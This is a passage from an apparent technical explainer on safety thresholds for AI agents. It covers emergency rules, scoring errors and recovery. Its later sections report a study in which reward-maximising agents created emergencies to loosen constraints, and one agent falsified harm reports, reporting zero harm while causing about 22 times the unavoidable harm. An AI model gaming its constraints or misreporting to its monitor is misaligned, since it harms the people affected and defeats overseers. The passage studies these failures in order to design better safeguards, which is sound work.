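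Measuring violations has its own problems. Under a strict ranking, a car would accept any number of minor violations to reduce a major one slightly, unless the designer adds some slack. The ranking also contains moral decisions. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car that can't stop must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. It hits the obstacle if collisions that are its own fault rank as worse than those caused by others, but a different ranking could make it hit the vehicle instead.

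An agent also needs more accurate scores in an emergency than at other times. In the water-request world, the correct scores are 1 for harmless actions, 0.2 for missing a request and 0 for poisoning someone, and actions pass from 0.5 upward. If every learned score is within 0.3 of its correct value, the agent still chooses correctly whenever a harmless action exists. But if it has to choose between the two harms, learned scores of 0.01 for missing the request and 0.29 for the poisoning would make it poison someone. The paper's guarantee for such cases therefore requires errors below 0.1.

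That paper's rule limits the worst single harm but doesn't count how often it happens, so when one missed request is unavoidable, an action that leads to two can also pass. For option loss, the agent should compare actions by their total loss up to the end of the emergency, so that it doesn't treat breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equal.

The agent also has to return to normal operation afterwards. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism to the predictive filter for when a disturbance or a bad starting position has already broken the constraints. The mechanism softens the constraints and steers the system back towards states where the full constraints can hold.

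A person can take over if there is time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who needs that long to understand the situation can't prevent a crash 100 metres ahead. The agent should therefore first reach a state where waiting is safe. A household robot could close the main water valve, which it can easily undo, and then ask the owner about the pipe.

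### Whether trade-offs return

A critic can object that a least-violating rule gives up the main advantage of a threshold, which is that no amount of good makes up for a loss above $d$. An agent that chooses the smallest violation is weighing harms again, so the designer needs the rankings and precise measurements that the threshold was meant to avoid.

The usual reply is that this happens only in declared emergencies. As long as any action passes, the agent must take one that passes, no matter how high the task reward for another action is. Even in an emergency, the agent compares violations first and uses the task reward only to choose between actions whose violations are equal.

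The reply holds only if the agent can't declare emergencies too freely. The verifier should declare one only if the proved lower bound on the loss of every available action exceeds the threshold, $\min_a L^-(a) > d$. If time runs out before the verifier reaches an answer, the agent should use the fallback verified in advance rather than the least-violating rule. Even then, the critic is right that someone has to rank the harms. Leaving out the ranking doesn't avoid the decision, because the agent will still do something when every action fails.

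### Whether an agent can gain from an emergency

If the rules are looser in an emergency, an agent that maximises reward may benefit from causing one. In the earlier example with three plans, a threshold of 0.2 rules out the fast plan, which earns a reward of 1, so the agent picks the careful plan and earns 0.3. Suppose it can first take a step that looks harmless but leaves only the fast plan, such as starting a machine that it can't slow down or stop. The fast plan is then the least bad one available, so the looser rules allow it and the agent earns 1 instead of 0.3.

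The November 2026 paper measured this effect in two small worlds, the one with the water requests and one in which the agent has to answer people without using a harmful word. It compared three checks from the same 162 starting situations, with a high reward for the agent's own task:

| Check before each action | Unsafe actions permitted | Cases of avoidable harm | Average reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
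| All later steps | 0 | 0 | 22.7 |
| The next step only | 18 | 18 | 35.5 |
| None | 453 | 144 | 68.7 |

In all 18 cases in the second row, the agent worked on its own task while the water was poisoned and two steps remained, and then had no harmless action left. Putting off the request earned more reward, and the check didn't look far enough ahead to stop it, so the agent created emergencies without being designed to.

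Looking ahead removes this opportunity if the model is right, because the guaranteed harm level can't rise. But if the model omits a way into an emergency, a reward-maximising agent may find it. The designer can therefore also remove the benefit by giving no task reward from the start of an emergency until a person has reviewed it. In the machine example, the agent would then get 0 for the fast plan and 0.3 for the careful one.

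But an agent that loses its reward in an emergency has a reason to hide the emergency. In another trial from the same paper, an agent could falsify reports about the people waiting for water. When its measure of harm was trained on those reports, it falsified them on nearly every step. It caused about 22 times the unavoidable harm, while its reported harm was zero. An otherwise similar agent, whose measure depended on what actually happened to the people, caused only the unavoidable harm. The monitor that declares an emergency should therefore rely on sensors and records that the agent can't change.
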